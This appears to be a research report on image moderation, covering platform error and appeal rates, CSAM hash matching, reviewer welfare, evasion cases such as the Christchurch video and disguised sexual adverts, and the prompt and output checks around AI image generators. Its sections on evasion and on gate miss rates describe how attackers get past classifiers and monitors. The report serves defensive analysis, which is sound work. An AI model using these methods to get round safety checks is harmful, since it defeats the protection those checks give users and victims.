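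The share of appeals that succeed is usually higher than the error rate across all decisions, because people are more likely to appeal when they have a good case. Across the EU, platforms have reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users appealed since the DSA took effect, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). Users can also take a dispute to an independent body. These bodies overturned 52% of the cases they closed about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025. One of them, Appeals Centre Europe, received 43,000 disputes in the year to September 2026 and overturned about three-quarters of the decisions where it could review the content, according to its *Transparency Report Reveals Extent of Scams on Social Media* (2026). Only very determined users go that far, so this rate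 doesn't apply to platforms' decisions as a whole.

The share of removals that a platform reverses errs in the other direction. It is roughly

error rate × share of wrong removals that users appeal × share of those appeals that succeed.

Each of the last two factors is below 1, so the result is normally lower than the error rate, although correct removals that the platform reverses push it up a little. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) measures accuracy directly and reports that more than 90% of removals on Facebook worldwide and more than 87% on Instagram were correct, which Meta summarises as about one wrong removal in ten. If the one-in-ten rate also held for the posts in the table, about 2.4 million removals were wrong, and Facebook reversed 786,000 of them, or about a third.

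Meta's official indicator of accuracy under the DSA is an "automation overturn rate", the share of automated actions that it later reversed. The rate was 4.1% for Facebook and Instagram together, but it was higher for Facebook posts alone in all 24 EU languages, from 5.9% in Slovenian to 24.7% in Maltese. The combined figure must therefore include a lot of material that Meta rarely restores. Fake accounts may be part of it, since software closed more than 100 million of them on Facebook in those six months. Meta warns that some restored items weren't errors and that it doesn't restore every error.

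TikTok's figure seems to come from a better method. Global Dating Insights, a trade news site, reports that later checks confirmed 97.6% of TikTok's automated decisions in the second half of 2025. If those checks covered a random sample, the figure doesn't depend on who chose to complain.

Reversal rates also depend on how easy it is to appeal. Meta has promised to make its appeal system easier to use, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*. If more people then appeal, the overturn rate may rise even though the software makes no more mistakes. Sudden changes are more informative, since a jump in successful appeals can reveal a fault in the software. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) describes one such fault, a bug that briefly more than doubled the number of false positives on Meta's platforms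 in late 2025.

### Where the 0.12% comes from

Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel write that Meta reported a false positive rate of 0.12% after appeals for 2024, which they consider in line with their own projections for PhotoDNA. The figure comes from Meta's *Processing under EU Regulation 2021/1232* (2025), where Meta calls it an overturn rate. Hash matching flagged about 1.5 million images and videos in unencrypted private messages that involved an EU user. Users filed appeals for about 76,900 of them, and Meta restored about 1,800, which is 0.12% of the 1.5 million flagged.

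This number leaves out everyone Meta wrongly flagged who didn't appeal successfully. Its similarity to the projected figure is a coincidence, because the two have different denominators. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel estimated what share of innocent photos would match something on a list, while Meta divided by the photos that had already matched.

Microsoft's published figures allow a fairer comparison. It scanned 9.6 billion items worldwide in 2024 and identified about 26,000 (0.00027%) as CSAM, according to the European Commission's second report on the scanning law (2025). Even if all of those were mistakes, the false-positive rate would be almost 200 times lower than the 0.05% that the two researchers projected for a list of 10 million hashes. This suggests that celebrity portraits are an unusually hard test, but it isn't conclusive because Microsoft may have left out matches that its reviewers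 rejected.

Other companies calculate their errors from their reviewers' decisions. Google counts flagged items that its reviewers did not confirm, which for hash matching came to 10 of 1,834 in 2024, or 0.54%. Yubo, a social app for young people, reported that moderators took no action on 13% of the cases that its software had flagged as new CSAM or grooming. Both methods are better than counting appeals, since they don't rely on the accused person to find the mistake. The gap between the two rates is unsurprising, because recognising a known image is much easier than judging a new one or interpreting a conversation.

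That probably also explains why Facebook reversed 6.8% of removals in the table's child exploitation row, more than 50 times Meta's figure for private messages. The row includes nudity and new images, so it covers family photos like Mark's as well as copies of known abuse images.

Comparable figures may become harder to find because the scanning law, which included the duty to publish these reports, lapsed in the spring of 2026. Google, Meta, Microsoft and Snapchat said they would continue scanning, according to Agence Europe's *Despite expiry of ePrivacy derogation, four internet giants will continue to voluntarily*.

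### What the work does to reviewers

Reviewers see the worst material people upload, day after day, and some suffer lasting psychological damage. Dang, Riedl and Lease (2018), in *But Who Protects the Moderators?*, mention two Microsoft moderators who sued the company and said the work had given them post-traumatic stress disorder. Meta requires the firms that employ its reviewers to offer counselling and a support programme at any hour. Counselling helps reviewers after they have seen an image, but Dang and colleagues wanted them to see less of the image to begin with.

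They collected 785 images: 300 of sex or nudity, 239 of gore or violence, and 246 harmless ones. They planned to show these to paid online workers in six versions of a moderation task:

1. The image is unblurred.
2. It has a moderate blur (a Gaussian filter with a standard deviation of 7).
3. It has a heavy blur (a standard deviation of 14).
4. It has the heavy blur, but workers can click on parts to reveal them.
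5. It has the heavy blur, and parts become clear only while the mouse is over them.
6. It has the heavy blur, and workers can reduce it with a slider.

In each version, workers had to categorise the image, say whether it looked like a photograph of a real person or animal, and decide whether Facebook should allow it. They then answered questions about their mood and emotional exhaustion. The 2018 paper describes the design and predates the main experiment. In a 2020 follow-up, Das, Dang and Lease found that interactive blurring could reduce the emotional impact without making workers slower or less accurate. Interactive blurring lets a reviewer check an unclear detail without looking at the whole scene, which seems to be its main advantage over a fixed blur.

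Hash matching also protects reviewers, because nobody has to judge the same image each time someone uploads it. Reviewers still see some matched images, since Meta's staff, for example, audit daily samples of the matches in private messages. Such audits can reveal a wrong entry in the hash list that nobody has appealed.

### Reporting to NCMEC

US law (section 2258A of title 18) requires online services to report apparent CSAM to NCMEC once they know of it. The law doesn't require them to search for it, though most large services do. *Putting the Count Back Into Accountability* (2024), a study of transparency data, found that nearly all the organisations it surveyed scanned uploads with perceptual hashes. Facebook, Instagram and Threads together sent over 2.6 million reports in the last quarter of 2025, or about 28,000 a day.

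Human confirmation matters most for new images. A match with a known image relies on a person's earlier decision, but nobody has yet judged an image flagged only by a classifier. In 2023, Google had people review all suspected new CSAM before reporting it.

Human confirmation can also affect whether police need a warrant. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), a federal appeals court ruled that investigators had needed one to open four images that Google had reported based on hash matches, because no Google employee had looked at them. Other appeals courts have decided similar cases differently. Until that disagreement is resolved, a company that looks at images before reporting them may save investigators from having to get a warrant to open them.

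A reviewer can also make a report more useful. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* tells developers to include as much information as possible, such as IP addresses and device IDs, to help NCMEC send the report to the right place and help identify the suspect. It also recommends writing down in advance who reviews reports, how to escalate urgent cases and who may decide on penalties.

### Review after the gate has answered

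Meta decides half of all appeals on Facebook and Instagram within 54 minutes. That is quick for a platform, but too long for a user to wait for a VLM to explain a photo.

Hiring more reviewers wouldn't remove the delay. Suppose an AI service receives 10 million images a day and its gate is uncertain about one in 1,000. At 30 seconds each, reviewing those 10,000 images would take 83 hours, or about 14 people reviewing six hours a day. Many companies could afford that, but every user whose image went to review would wait at least half a minute, and far longer whenever a queue built up. The gate therefore has to decide without human review, which can only affect what happens afterwards.

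Decisions about accounts benefit most from this arrangement. The gate can refuse a suspicious upload at once and leave the ban or the report to a reviewer. The delay does little harm, because the refusal has already kept the model from answering. For example, OpenAI has seen users upload CSAM and ask ChatGPT to describe it in detail. Software detects the upload and stops the model from complying. OpenAI's child safety team then reports the case to NCMEC and investigates further if there is evidence of ongoing abuse.

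The queue for such cases can also be simpler than a platform's. Nobody else sees an image in a private chat, so v in the formula is close to zero and the expected harm is about p × h₀. Reach matters again if the model produces an image that the user can post elsewhere.

Appeals are much less useful for single refusals than for bans. A person with a broken boiler will reword the question or try another service rather than appeal, so a company can't conclude from a low number of appeals that its gate rarely makes mistakes. A button for reporting wrong refusals would still be worth having, since it takes a second to press and would help reviewers find false alarms. Attackers would press it too, so a person should check the reported cases before the company uses them as training labels.

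A reviewer's decision comes too late for the user who sent the image, but it can help later users. If reviewers notice that the gate keeps refusing rifle photos from people who ask about safe storage, engineers can retrain the classifier on those cases or correct the written policy.

Until recently, small developers had to build or buy the software for all this. Coop is a free review tool from the nonprofit ROOST that developers run on their own servers. ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) lists review queues, automatic enforcement rules, appeals and reporting to NCMEC among its functions. OpenAI gives its new CSAM classifier only to organisations that can review what it flags and report it to NCMEC, and ROOST says Coop is the only free tool that does both. But Coop doesn't supply the reviewers, so in a company of three people, one will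 have to look at the images, probably without the training or counselling that a large platform can provide.

### Private chats

OpenAI says that its human experts review material for child abuse only when a classifier has flagged it, and that only trained experts on the responsible teams can see it. Such a rule makes sense because the images people show a chatbot, such as photos of their rashes, bank letters and children, are often more private than the pictures they post on a social network for others to see.

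Reviewers see the classifier's false alarms but not its misses. If the company retrains the classifier only on their decisions, it may learn to flag less without learning what it has overlooked. The problem is milder on platforms, where users report some of the posts that the software missed. A chat has no other users to report misses. A student who asks a model to undress a classmate in a photo will not report the request, and the classmate may learn of it only if the picture circulates.

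A company could have people read unflagged chats as well, but that would greatly intrude on users' privacy. In the previous section's example of a million images, the filter missed five violations among nearly 990,000 unflagged images. Reviewers would have to look at almost 200,000 private pictures to find each one, compared with about 106 for each violation among the flagged images. Random audits are still the most direct way to estimate how many violations the filter misses, but a company would have to keep the samples small or ask users for permission.

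Outsiders may soon learn more about how OpenAI handles these cases. The EU added ChatGPT to its list of very large search engines in August 2026, according to *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026). Newly listed services have six months to publish their first full report, so OpenAI's is due by February 2027. Because the listing treats ChatGPT as a search engine, the report may not cover images that users upload.

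## How have people evaded image moderation, and what does that predict for input gates?

On 15 March 2019 a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and broadcast the attack live on Facebook. In the next 24 hours people tried to upload about 1.5 million copies of the video, and roughly one in five got past Facebook's matching software. Matching software has the same trouble with still images. Many of the people whose copies got through weren't trying to evade detection.

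### The Christchurch video

The live broadcast of the New Zealand attack lasted about 17 minutes and had fewer than 200 views while it was live. According to Facebook's account, *A Further Update on New Zealand Terrorist Attack* (Rosen, 2019), nobody reported it during that time. Facebook's classifiers didn't flag it either, because they had been trained on too few similar videos. More sensitive classifiers might also have flagged thousands of harmless streams, such as video games that look similar, and reviewers could have missed the real attack among them. The first user report came 12 minutes after the broadcast ended. Facebook removed the video within minutes of hearing from the police, but by then it had about 4,000 views, and a user of the forum 8chan had posted a link to a copy.

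Facebook hashed the New Zealand shooting video so that its software could remove similar copies automatically. In the first 24 hours, it blocked more than 1.2 million copies at upload, about 80% of those it found, and removed about 300,000 others after people had posted them. Attempted uploads to YouTube peaked at one per second, according to The Atlantic's *Why The New Zealand Shooting Video Keeps Circulating* (2019).

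The software missed so many copies because they differed from one another, and Facebook found more than 800 visually distinct versions. A core group kept editing the video to defeat detection. A much wider group changed it by accident, for example by filming a television or recording a computer screen. Websites also re-cut it to attract visitors, and some people shared it to condemn the attack. Rosen contrasts this with official ISIS propaganda, which circulates among committed followers and which broadcasters don't show again. Facebook caught some of the altered copies by matching the soundtrack, but a still image sent to a VLM has no soundtrack.

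Copies kept appearing for months, and by the end of September 2019 Facebook had removed 4.5 million pieces of content related to the attack, 97% of them before any user reported them, according to RNZ's *Facebook reports removing millions of Christchurch mosque shooting posts* (2019). The other 3% is about 135,000 pieces. About a year after the attack, Tech Transparency Project's *Broken Promises* found more clips on Facebook, some of them edited. Two were behind a graphic content warning that viewers could click past. Facebook had apparently noticed those two and applied the wrong rule, so better matching would not have fixed the mistake.

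### What Facebook and the shared list changed

Facebook sent its 800 or so versions of the video to the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), which runs the industry's shared list of terrorist material. It also shared web addresses where the video could be found, according to *Update on New Zealand* (Sonderby, 2019). Listing every variant is the most direct response to altered copies, and it works if people upload the same variants again. Facebook's child-safety figures offer some support for this. Its removals of child nudity and exploitation doubled from 5.8 million in the first quarter of 2019 to 11.6 million in the third. *Community Standards Enforcement Report, November 2019 Edition* (Rosen, 2019) credits a better process for adding confirmed violations to the company's own list, though people may also have uploaded more.

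Facebook had too little first-person footage of shootings to train its classifier, so it arranged to get video from police firearms training in Britain and the United States, as The Week's *How police footage will help Facebook target mass shooter live streams* describes. According to an internal document reported by Gizmodo, the existing system could detect violence only after five minutes of broadcast, nearly a third of the length of the Christchurch stream. Retraining a classifier on content it missed is sound practice, but it comes after the harm, and for rare events there may be almost no such content to train on.

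Facebook also restricted who could broadcast. From May 2019, a user who broke its most serious rules even once lost access to live video for a set period, such as 30 days. *Protecting Facebook Live From Abuse and Investing in Manipulated Media Research* (Rosen, 2019) announced this restriction and $7.5 million for university research, partly on how to tell people who deliberately alter a video from those who unwittingly share it. The company rejected a time delay on live video, arguing that it couldn't help with millions of broadcasts a day and would slow down the user reports it relied on. An input gate gets no user reports, so a short delay would do much less harm there.

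GIFCT built a procedure for such emergencies, in which its members alert each other and add hashes of the attacker's material to the shared list. They first used it in October 2019, when a gunman livestreamed an attack on a synagogue in Halle, Germany. GIFCT's *Our Work Continues* counts only 36 visually distinct videos from that attack. The new procedure may have kept the number low, or the Halle video may have attracted less interest. The companies didn't release the figures that might show which, as the Otago Daily Times reported at the time in *Social networks withhold data on shooting video*.

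Attackers still make such videos. GIFCT's *Incident Response Activity* lists 21 uses of the procedure from January to early October 2026. Seven were for material that attackers had produced themselves, compared with two in all of 2025.

The shared list grew from about 200,000 hashes in July 2019 to 2.4 million at the end of 2025. According to GIFCT's *2025 Annual and Transparency Report* (2026), those 2.4 million hashes represent about 408,000 distinct items, or roughly six hashes per item. The Christchurch label covers 90,772 hashes. At six per item, that would be around 15,000 distinct pictures and clips, although the ratio for this attack may well be different.

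When an item matches this list, each company checks it and applies its own rules before deciding whether to remove it, because a clip that one site bans may be news on another. There is no time for that check at an input gate, and a teacher may have good reason to ask a model about a propaganda poster. So it seems better for a match with a terrorism list to trigger a closer look at the request than an automatic refusal. Errors are also likely to stay on the list for a long time, since members had given feedback on only about 2% of the hashes.

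### Disguised sexual advertising

Advertisers of pornography and illegal services have a steadier motive than the people who spread the Christchurch video, and they alter still images. In *Stealthy Porn*, Yuan, Tang and colleagues (2019) collected about four million images from Baidu Tieba and Sina Weibo, two Chinese social networks that ban sexual content, and found 4,353 disguised sexual advertisements, or about one image in 930. The advertisers had distorted the pictures or covered parts of them. A person would notice the changes at once, but enough remained visible to attract customers.

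The researchers ran these images through four widely used detectors, from Google, Baidu, Yahoo and Clarifai. The best caught about 40% of them, and 35.6% got past all four. These figures don't apply to sexual images in general, because the researchers had kept only images that evaded at least one detector. But they do show how little one detector adds to another. If the four had missed images independently, about 19% would have got past them all, and the way the researchers chose the images should have made the figure even lower. (Some of the images may have been harmless ones that the researchers' own tool had flagged wrongly, but probably not enough to explain the gap.)

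Yuan and colleagues also looked for adversarial examples, which are images with changes too small to see, calculated to fool a particular classifier. Academic work on evasion had concentrated on these, but the researchers found none in use. Their tool could have caught them, since it flagged 196 of the 200 they made to test it. Crude distortion evidently worked well enough in 2018. I expect people who attack gates to start with crude methods too, and to move on only when those stop working.

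The advertiser can distort a picture only so far, because customers still have to recognise it. An attacker trying to get past an input gate needs only the model to recognise it. A large VLM may still understand a picture too degraded for a small classifier, so the gate could miss it. An operator can measure how often this happens by degrading its own test images and counting those that the model still describes correctly but the gate no longer flags.

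The largest advertising campaign used 1,325 images and 1,314 accounts over three months, and 1,238 of the images were versions of the same picture. The images all led to just 19 web addresses, so a moderator who traced the addresses could have found the whole campaign without recognising any altered picture. Account and network signals, meaning evidence about who is posting and what connects the posts, are useful mainly because they are often harder to change than the image. An image sent to a VLM needs no web address, so a gate can't use that clue and has to rely on the account.

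Yuan and colleagues found that 1,676 of the roughly 3,550 accounts that had posted these advertisements were hijacked. Banning those accounts stops the advertising but also punishes the people who lost control of them.

### Banned users who return

Opening a new account is the simplest way round a ban. Youn (2019) reported in *Facebook takes down more than 3 billion fake accounts in 6 months* that Facebook removed more than three billion fake accounts in the six months to March 2019 and attributed an increase to automated attacks. Most of those accounts can't have belonged to returning users, but they show how easy accounts can be to create.

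*Characterizing, Detecting, and Predicting Online Ban Evasion* (Niverthi, Verma and Kumar, 2022) documents 8,551 pairs of Wikipedia accounts in which a banned user opened a second account and moderators later banned that one too. Half of the users came back in under five days. The typical second account lasted three and a half days, compared with 18 for the first, so moderators seem to have become quicker at catching them. But 31.8% of the second accounts outlasted the first. Those users tended to swear less and choose less similar names, but they returned to the same pages even more than the others did.

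These figures cover only evaders whom moderators caught, and they concern text edits. Evaders who were never linked to their old accounts presumably lasted longer. The paper cites Reddit's estimate that its moderators identify about 10% of evaders.

Niverthi and colleagues then trained a simple classifier to recognise a returning user after three edits. It gave a randomly chosen returning account a higher score than a randomly chosen honest one about 85% of the time. The scores are useful for deciding which accounts to watch, but most flags would be wrong because honest newcomers vastly outnumber returning offenders. Once a new account has misbehaved, matching it to the banned account is much easier. Given a known returning account, the classifier nearly always ranked the right banned account at or near the top.

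A chat service could look for similar continuity in what people ask and upload, but it would have to compare private conversations across accounts. Comparing payment details is less intrusive and probably more reliable. The researchers note that evasion is easier to spot on sites such as eBay, which hold bank details. An AI company has similar information about paying subscribers but much less about free users.

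### Trying again in private

If a post on a social network is still up after an hour, the uploader can't tell whether the software cleared it or hasn't examined it yet. A user of an AI model knows within seconds whether an attempt worked, and can change the picture or the wording and try again. Nobody else sees the attempts, so nobody else can report them.

A single successful evasion also matters more at an input gate than on a social network. Facebook could limit the harm from the 300,000 copies by deleting them, because the harm grew with the number of views. If a model gives someone instructions for making a weapon, deleting the conversation afterwards achieves little.

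A gate can at least hide its scores from attackers. If it displayed a score of 0.62 for one picture and 0.55 for an altered version, the user would know that the change had helped. From two plain refusals, the user would learn only that both attempts failed. Innocent users need to know roughly which rule caused the refusal, but they have little use for a number. A company that uses a public classifier as its gate can't keep the scores secret, because anyone can query the same classifier.

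Secrecy also hurts defenders. The KU Leuven researchers who found PhotoDNA's wrongful matches had to work with leaked code, so Microsoft's secrecy had mostly delayed independent testing. But the consultancy BSR, which reviewed the Lantern programme for sharing child-safety signals, warned that publishing details might help malicious actors manipulate it. BSR suggested giving some information only to selected outsiders and the rest to everyone, which seems right for input gates too.

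### Twenty attempts

Suppose a gate catches 96% of harmful attempts, and each attempt is independent of the others. The chance that it catches all of n attempts is 0.96ⁿ, so the chance that at least one gets through is

1 − 0.96ⁿ.

For 20 attempts this is 1 − 0.442, or about 56%. The table gives the same calculation for other gates.

| Share of attempts caught | 1 attempt | 5 attempts | 20 attempts | 100 attempts |
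|---|---|---|---|---|
| 96% | 4% | 18% | 56% | 98% |
| 99% | 1% | 5% | 18% | 63% |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 2% | 10% |

To keep the chance that at least one of 20 attempts gets through below 1%, the gate would have to catch about 99.95% of attempts. No classifier described so far comes close to that rate on difficult images.

But real attempts are not independent. The same picture with the same request usually gets the same verdict, so repeating it rarely helps. Attackers also differ in what they want and how well they disguise it. Suppose the gate misses 0.1% of attempts by nine attackers in ten and 39% of attempts by the tenth. It catches 96% of attempts on average. After 20 attempts each, the tenth attacker has almost certainly succeeded at least once, but only about 2% of the others have, so the overall share is about 12%. For the same average catch rate, differences of this kind between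 attackers always bring the share below 56%.

Learning has the opposite effect. If the attacker's chance of success starts at 4% and rises by one percentage point after each refusal, the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts is about 95%. Attackers also learn from each other, as the group that kept re-editing the Christchurch video presumably did. Once someone publishes a method that works, the next person's first attempt may succeed.

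So 56% is neither an upper nor a lower limit. An operator can get a better estimate by letting testers keep trying to get past the gate and recording how many succeed within 20 attempts. Recall on a fixed set of images doesn't measure this, because those images don't change in response to a refusal.

### Limits on the account

A service can control the number of attempts more easily than its classifier's recall. If it suspends an account after three caught attempts, the chance of success on that account is 1 − 0.96³, or 11.5%. An attacker who wants 20 attempts then needs seven accounts. Someone who keeps opening accounts until one attempt succeeds will need about nine on average. If each account costs $20 to set up, a success costs around $170, which would stop casual attackers but not determined criminals.

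The limit also slows attackers. If an attacker took as long to come back as the typical banned user on Wikipedia, 20 attempts would take about a month. But an attacker can prepare several accounts in advance, so the delay depends on whether the service can link them and count their attempts together. OpenAI's 24-hour pause for people who look for child abuse material has a similar effect. At one attempt a day, 20 attempts would take nearly three weeks, and OpenAI may impose longer restrictions before then.

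A badly designed limit on flags would punish many innocent users. Suppose the gate wrongly flags 2% of acceptable images. About a third of the people who send 100 acceptable images will get three or more false alarms, and a lifetime limit of three would suspend them all. If the service acts only on three flags within ten images, the chance that an innocent user reaches the limit in any given ten is below one in 1,000. But false alarms can come in clusters, and a patient attacker can avoid the limit by mixing in harmless pictures. I would therefore count only flags for serious harms and make the first penalty a short pause.

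A limit also has to cover the activity being abused. The man who threatened the journalist on Instagram lost live video but could still post pictures. A gate would make the same mistake if it switched off image editing for someone who could get the same help by uploading pictures to the chat. Business accounts are different because one developer's account may carry requests from thousands of people. Suspending it would cut off all of them, so the developer needs to pass on an identifier for each user.

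### Sharing signals between companies

An attacker who runs out of accounts at one company can go to another. Lantern is meant to address this problem for child exploitation. When a member company finds an offender, it can share hashes, web addresses, account details or search terms, and the others check whether the same person or material is on their services. As with GIFCT's list, shared information doesn't trigger action automatically, and each company has to find a violation of its own rules before it acts.

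The Tech Coalition's *Lantern transparency report 2025* describes a case that began with a 17-year-old in Brazil who appeared to have coerced girls into producing abuse material. Meta shared account names and links from its investigation, and Roblox used them to find alternate accounts of someone it had already banned for child exploitation content. Roblox could not easily have made that connection with a better image classifier.

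Members shared 983,602 signals in 2025, but 96% of them were web addresses and hashes. Only 6,941, or 0.7%, were account information, the kind most useful for recognising a returning offender. The companies reported acting against 31,504 accounts as a result of the shared signals, down from 102,082 in 2024 (Tech Coalition, *Lantern Transparency Report 2024*). Reporting is voluntary and companies keep changing how they count, so the fall may not mean that Lantern has become less effective. But the Tech Coalition acknowledges a decline in account signals and wants members to share several pieces of information about each offender.

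AI companies have only begun to take part. Lantern's signals about AI-related abuse rose from 327 in 2024 to 5,641 in 2025, but they were all web addresses from social media companies, mostly links to services that digitally undress people in photos. Lantern planned to bring in more signals from AI companies in 2026. Anthropic joined GIFCT in 2025, but GIFCT doesn't name it among the members that use the shared list or are connecting to it.

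## What do AI companies now place in front of their image models?

People create 4 billion images a week with OpenAI's image models, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026). Suppose one request in 10,000 (an invented figure) deliberately seeks a forbidden picture. That would be 400,000 attempts a week, and a gate that stopped 99% of them would still let 4,000 through.

OpenAI publishes system cards explaining how it tested and safeguarded its image generators. Its *Deployment safety* page lists one for Images 2.6, released in November 2026. The cards for Images 2.5 (September) and Images 2.0 (April) describe the screening step by step and report how often it fails.

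### The gate around ChatGPT's image generator

Both cards describe the arrangement already outlined for Images 2.5. A first check can refuse the request, and a safety reasoning model acts as a monitor, examining both the generator's inputs and the finished picture.

In the April version, the first check consisted of safety classifiers. By the September version, OpenAI was using a language model to compare requests with its policies and had added a combined analysis of the prompt and any uploaded image to catch malicious edits.

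The monitor checks every request that reaches it, not only the suspicious ones, so it isn't a cascade like TikTok's. It can be fairly slow because generating an image is slow too. Images 2.6 takes at least six seconds, so a one-second check would lengthen the wait by at most a sixth. The same check would be much more noticeable in front of a model that begins its text reply after half a second.

Some misuse becomes apparent only over several requests, so OpenAI also reviews conversations afterwards. For biological risks, it combines reasoning models with human reviewers and suspends some accounts that show a continuing pattern of misuse. This policy followed a test in which a bioweapons expert examined pictures, such as infographics, that Images 2.0 had drawn in response to dangerous prompts. The expert judged a few of them accurate enough that they might help a novice. OpenAI's *ChatGPT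 Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) reports that the monitor's precision and recall on 772 such images were comparable to those of the company's text checks, but gives neither figure.

OpenAI also puts an invisible watermark in its pictures. This can help the company find harmful images it failed to block, though it can't stop a harmful request. If a fake nude of a student circulates at school and somebody reports it, the watermark may show that the image came from ChatGPT.

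### What changed in Images 2.5

OpenAI tested two models in the Images 2.5 series, Sunburst and Flare, on prompts designed to produce forbidden images. With Sunburst, 1.09% of the prompts led to a forbidden image that the user would have seen, compared with 1.41% for Flare and 1.64% for Images 2.0.

The fall from 1.64% to 1.09% is a reduction of a third, but it was not statistically significant. OpenAI used McNemar's test, which ignores the prompts on which both systems had the same outcome and checks whether the rest favour one system more than chance would explain. There were too few failures to rule out chance. In the extremism category, for example, the shown rate fell from 2.56% to zero. Those percentages fit a set of only 39 prompts, in which case the improvement came from a single picture.

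Two other measures did change significantly with Sunburst. The share of prompts that ended in a safe image rose from 75.2% to 77.0%, and the share that the system blocked fell from 23.1% to 21.9%. The published figures don't show whether the generator drew harmless images more often or the checks blocked fewer harmless images.

The categories differ much more than the versions do. These are some of the results for Sunburst:

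| Type of prompt | Safe image | Blocked | Violating image shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% |
| Hate | 87.7% | 11.9% | 0.36% |
| Self-harm | 76.6% | 22.3% | 1.13% |
| Violent and nonviolent wrongdoing | 86.9% | 10.2% | 2.86% |

Nearly all the protection against sexual images came from blocking. For hate, the generator usually drew something acceptable, so much less needed to be blocked. The system was weakest on wrongdoing. Of the prompts that didn't end in a safe image, it blocked 99% of the sexual ones but only 78% of those about wrongdoing, probably because nudity is visible, while a picture that helps someone commit a crime may look like an ordinary diagram or document.

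These rates are for single attempts. At 1.09% per attempt, someone who tried 20 times would have about a 20% chance of getting at least one violating picture, if the attempts were independent.

The two cards also give different failure rates for the same product. The April card implies that 0.9% of adversarial attempts on Images 2.0 in standard mode would have ended in a violating image, compared with 1.64% in the September card. OpenAI presumably changed the prompts, the grading or the configuration, so versions can be compared fairly only within one card.

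### How far the two checks overlap

The April card reports how often each check catches a violation on its own and how often at least one of them does. Such figures are rare in this field. OpenAI let the generator draw pictures from adversarial prompts, and an automated grader judged each picture ten times. OpenAI used the consensus to decide which pictures violated its rules, then counted how many of those each check would have stopped.

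It did this in both standard mode and thinking mode, where the model reasons about the request and can use tools such as web search before generating an image.

| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Images generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Judged to violate | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Caught by the prompt check | 529 (77.2%) | 222 (47.8%) |
| Caught by the image check | 598 (87.3%) | 357 (76.9%) |
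| Caught by at least one | 658 (96.1%) | 406 (87.5%) |
| Missed by both | 27 (3.9%) | 58 (12.5%) |

If the checks missed pictures independently, the combined recall in standard mode would be

1 − (1 − 0.772) × (1 − 0.873) = 97.1%.

In standard mode, the observed figure was 96.1%, about one percentage point below what independence would give. In thinking mode, the observed figure was 87.5%, and independence would give 88.0%. The checks therefore overlapped very little. The one-point difference in standard mode still matters because misses are so rare. There, 27 violating pictures got past both checks, while independence predicts about 20.

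In standard mode, the prompt check caught 69% of the pictures that the image check missed and 78% of those that the image check caught. That gap is about as large as chance alone could plausibly produce. In thinking mode, the figures were 46% and 48%, practically no difference.

This is a far better result than in 2018, when disguised advertisements defeated four nudity detectors together. All four detectors looked at the same picture, so a distortion that fooled one tended to fool the rest. OpenAI's prompt check examines the user's words and its image check examines the generated picture, so innocent wording does little to hide a violent picture from the image check. An operator who wants a second layer should probably give priority to one that uses different evidence over one with a slightly higher score.

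The recall figures may still be somewhat too high. The grader and the monitor are both AI systems, and if both overlook the same kind of violation, those pictures never enter the 685 and aren't counted as misses.

### Why a check before generation isn't enough

With the prompt check alone, 156 of the 685 violating pictures in standard mode would have reached the user. Adding the image check cut this to 27. In thinking mode, the prompt check alone would have let through 242 of 464 violating pictures, more than half. Both checks together let through 58.

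The checks did worse in thinking mode, presumably because the violations left for them to catch were harder cases. OpenAI trained the thinking model to turn a harmful request into a harmless picture where it can, so only 6.7% of its pictures violated the rules, compared with 22.0% in standard mode. Blatant requests are presumably the easiest to make safe, and they are also the easiest for a prompt check to catch. The model may also add details that were not in the prompt, from its own planning or from the web.

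Thinking mode was no less safe overall than standard mode, despite its lower recall (87.5%, against 96.1%). It showed a violating picture in 58 of 6,944 attempts (0.8%), and standard mode did so in 27 of 3,112 (0.9%). Comparing recall alone would make thinking mode look about three times as dangerous, because it missed 12.5% of violating pictures and standard mode missed 3.9%.

Screening an image generator depends heavily on the output check, because the prompt check runs before the picture exists and the generator can interpret a prompt in many ways. The prompt check is still worth running because it caught 60 violating pictures in standard mode that the output check missed. Blocking a prompt also saves the computation needed to generate a picture that would not be shown.

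The table counts violating pictures that the generator drew, and has no separate row for uploaded images that the monitor blocked. Uploading a photo of a neighbour and asking for a degrading edit is a different problem from typing a violent prompt, so the published recall might not apply to it.

### Uploads at OpenAI, Anthropic and Runway

The companies have published the most detail about screening uploads for CSAM. In September 2025, OpenAI said it matched uploads against hashes of images its child safety team had flagged and against a vetted hash library from Thorn, an American nonprofit that builds child-safety software. It said it also used Thorn's classifier to look for new material. Social networks use the same combination of hashes and a classifier. OpenAI has since released its own CSAM classifier and published a model card for it. *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for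 Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) calls this a rare move in a field with very little transparency.

Tech Policy Press' *Why AI Model Cards Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* counted fewer than five commercial classifiers for new CSAM and found that Thorn's and Google's made up most of the outside tools that platforms had disclosed using. Services that rely on the same classifier probably share its blind spots, so an image that gets past one may get past the others. A separately trained classifier could therefore be useful even if it were no more accurate.

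Anthropic's Claude models read images but, as of May 2025, did not produce them. Anthropic's *Progress on our Child Safety Commitments* (2025) says the company matched images uploaded to its own services against hashes of known CSAM and reported 859 images to NCMEC between April 2024 and March 2025. The company was still looking for tools to detect new CSAM and intimate images shared without consent. It also ran classifiers on users' prompts and the model's answers, and a violation could lead to a warning, a suspension or an automatic change to the request before the model answered. Social networks don't normally rewrite users' posts, so changing the request is more specific to AI services.

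Anthropic's hash matching covered only its own services. Anthropic left other companies that offer Claude to handle screening on their own platforms. So the same photo sent to the same model may go through different checks depending on which company's service the user chose.

*Our Approach to Child Safety* (McDowell, 2026) describes the checks used by Runway, which makes AI tools for generating video and images. Runway checks everything users provide against lists of known CSAM and with a classifier for new CSAM. Other classifiers screen for attempts to create such material. People review every flagged item, and the company sent NCMEC 516 reports in 2025.

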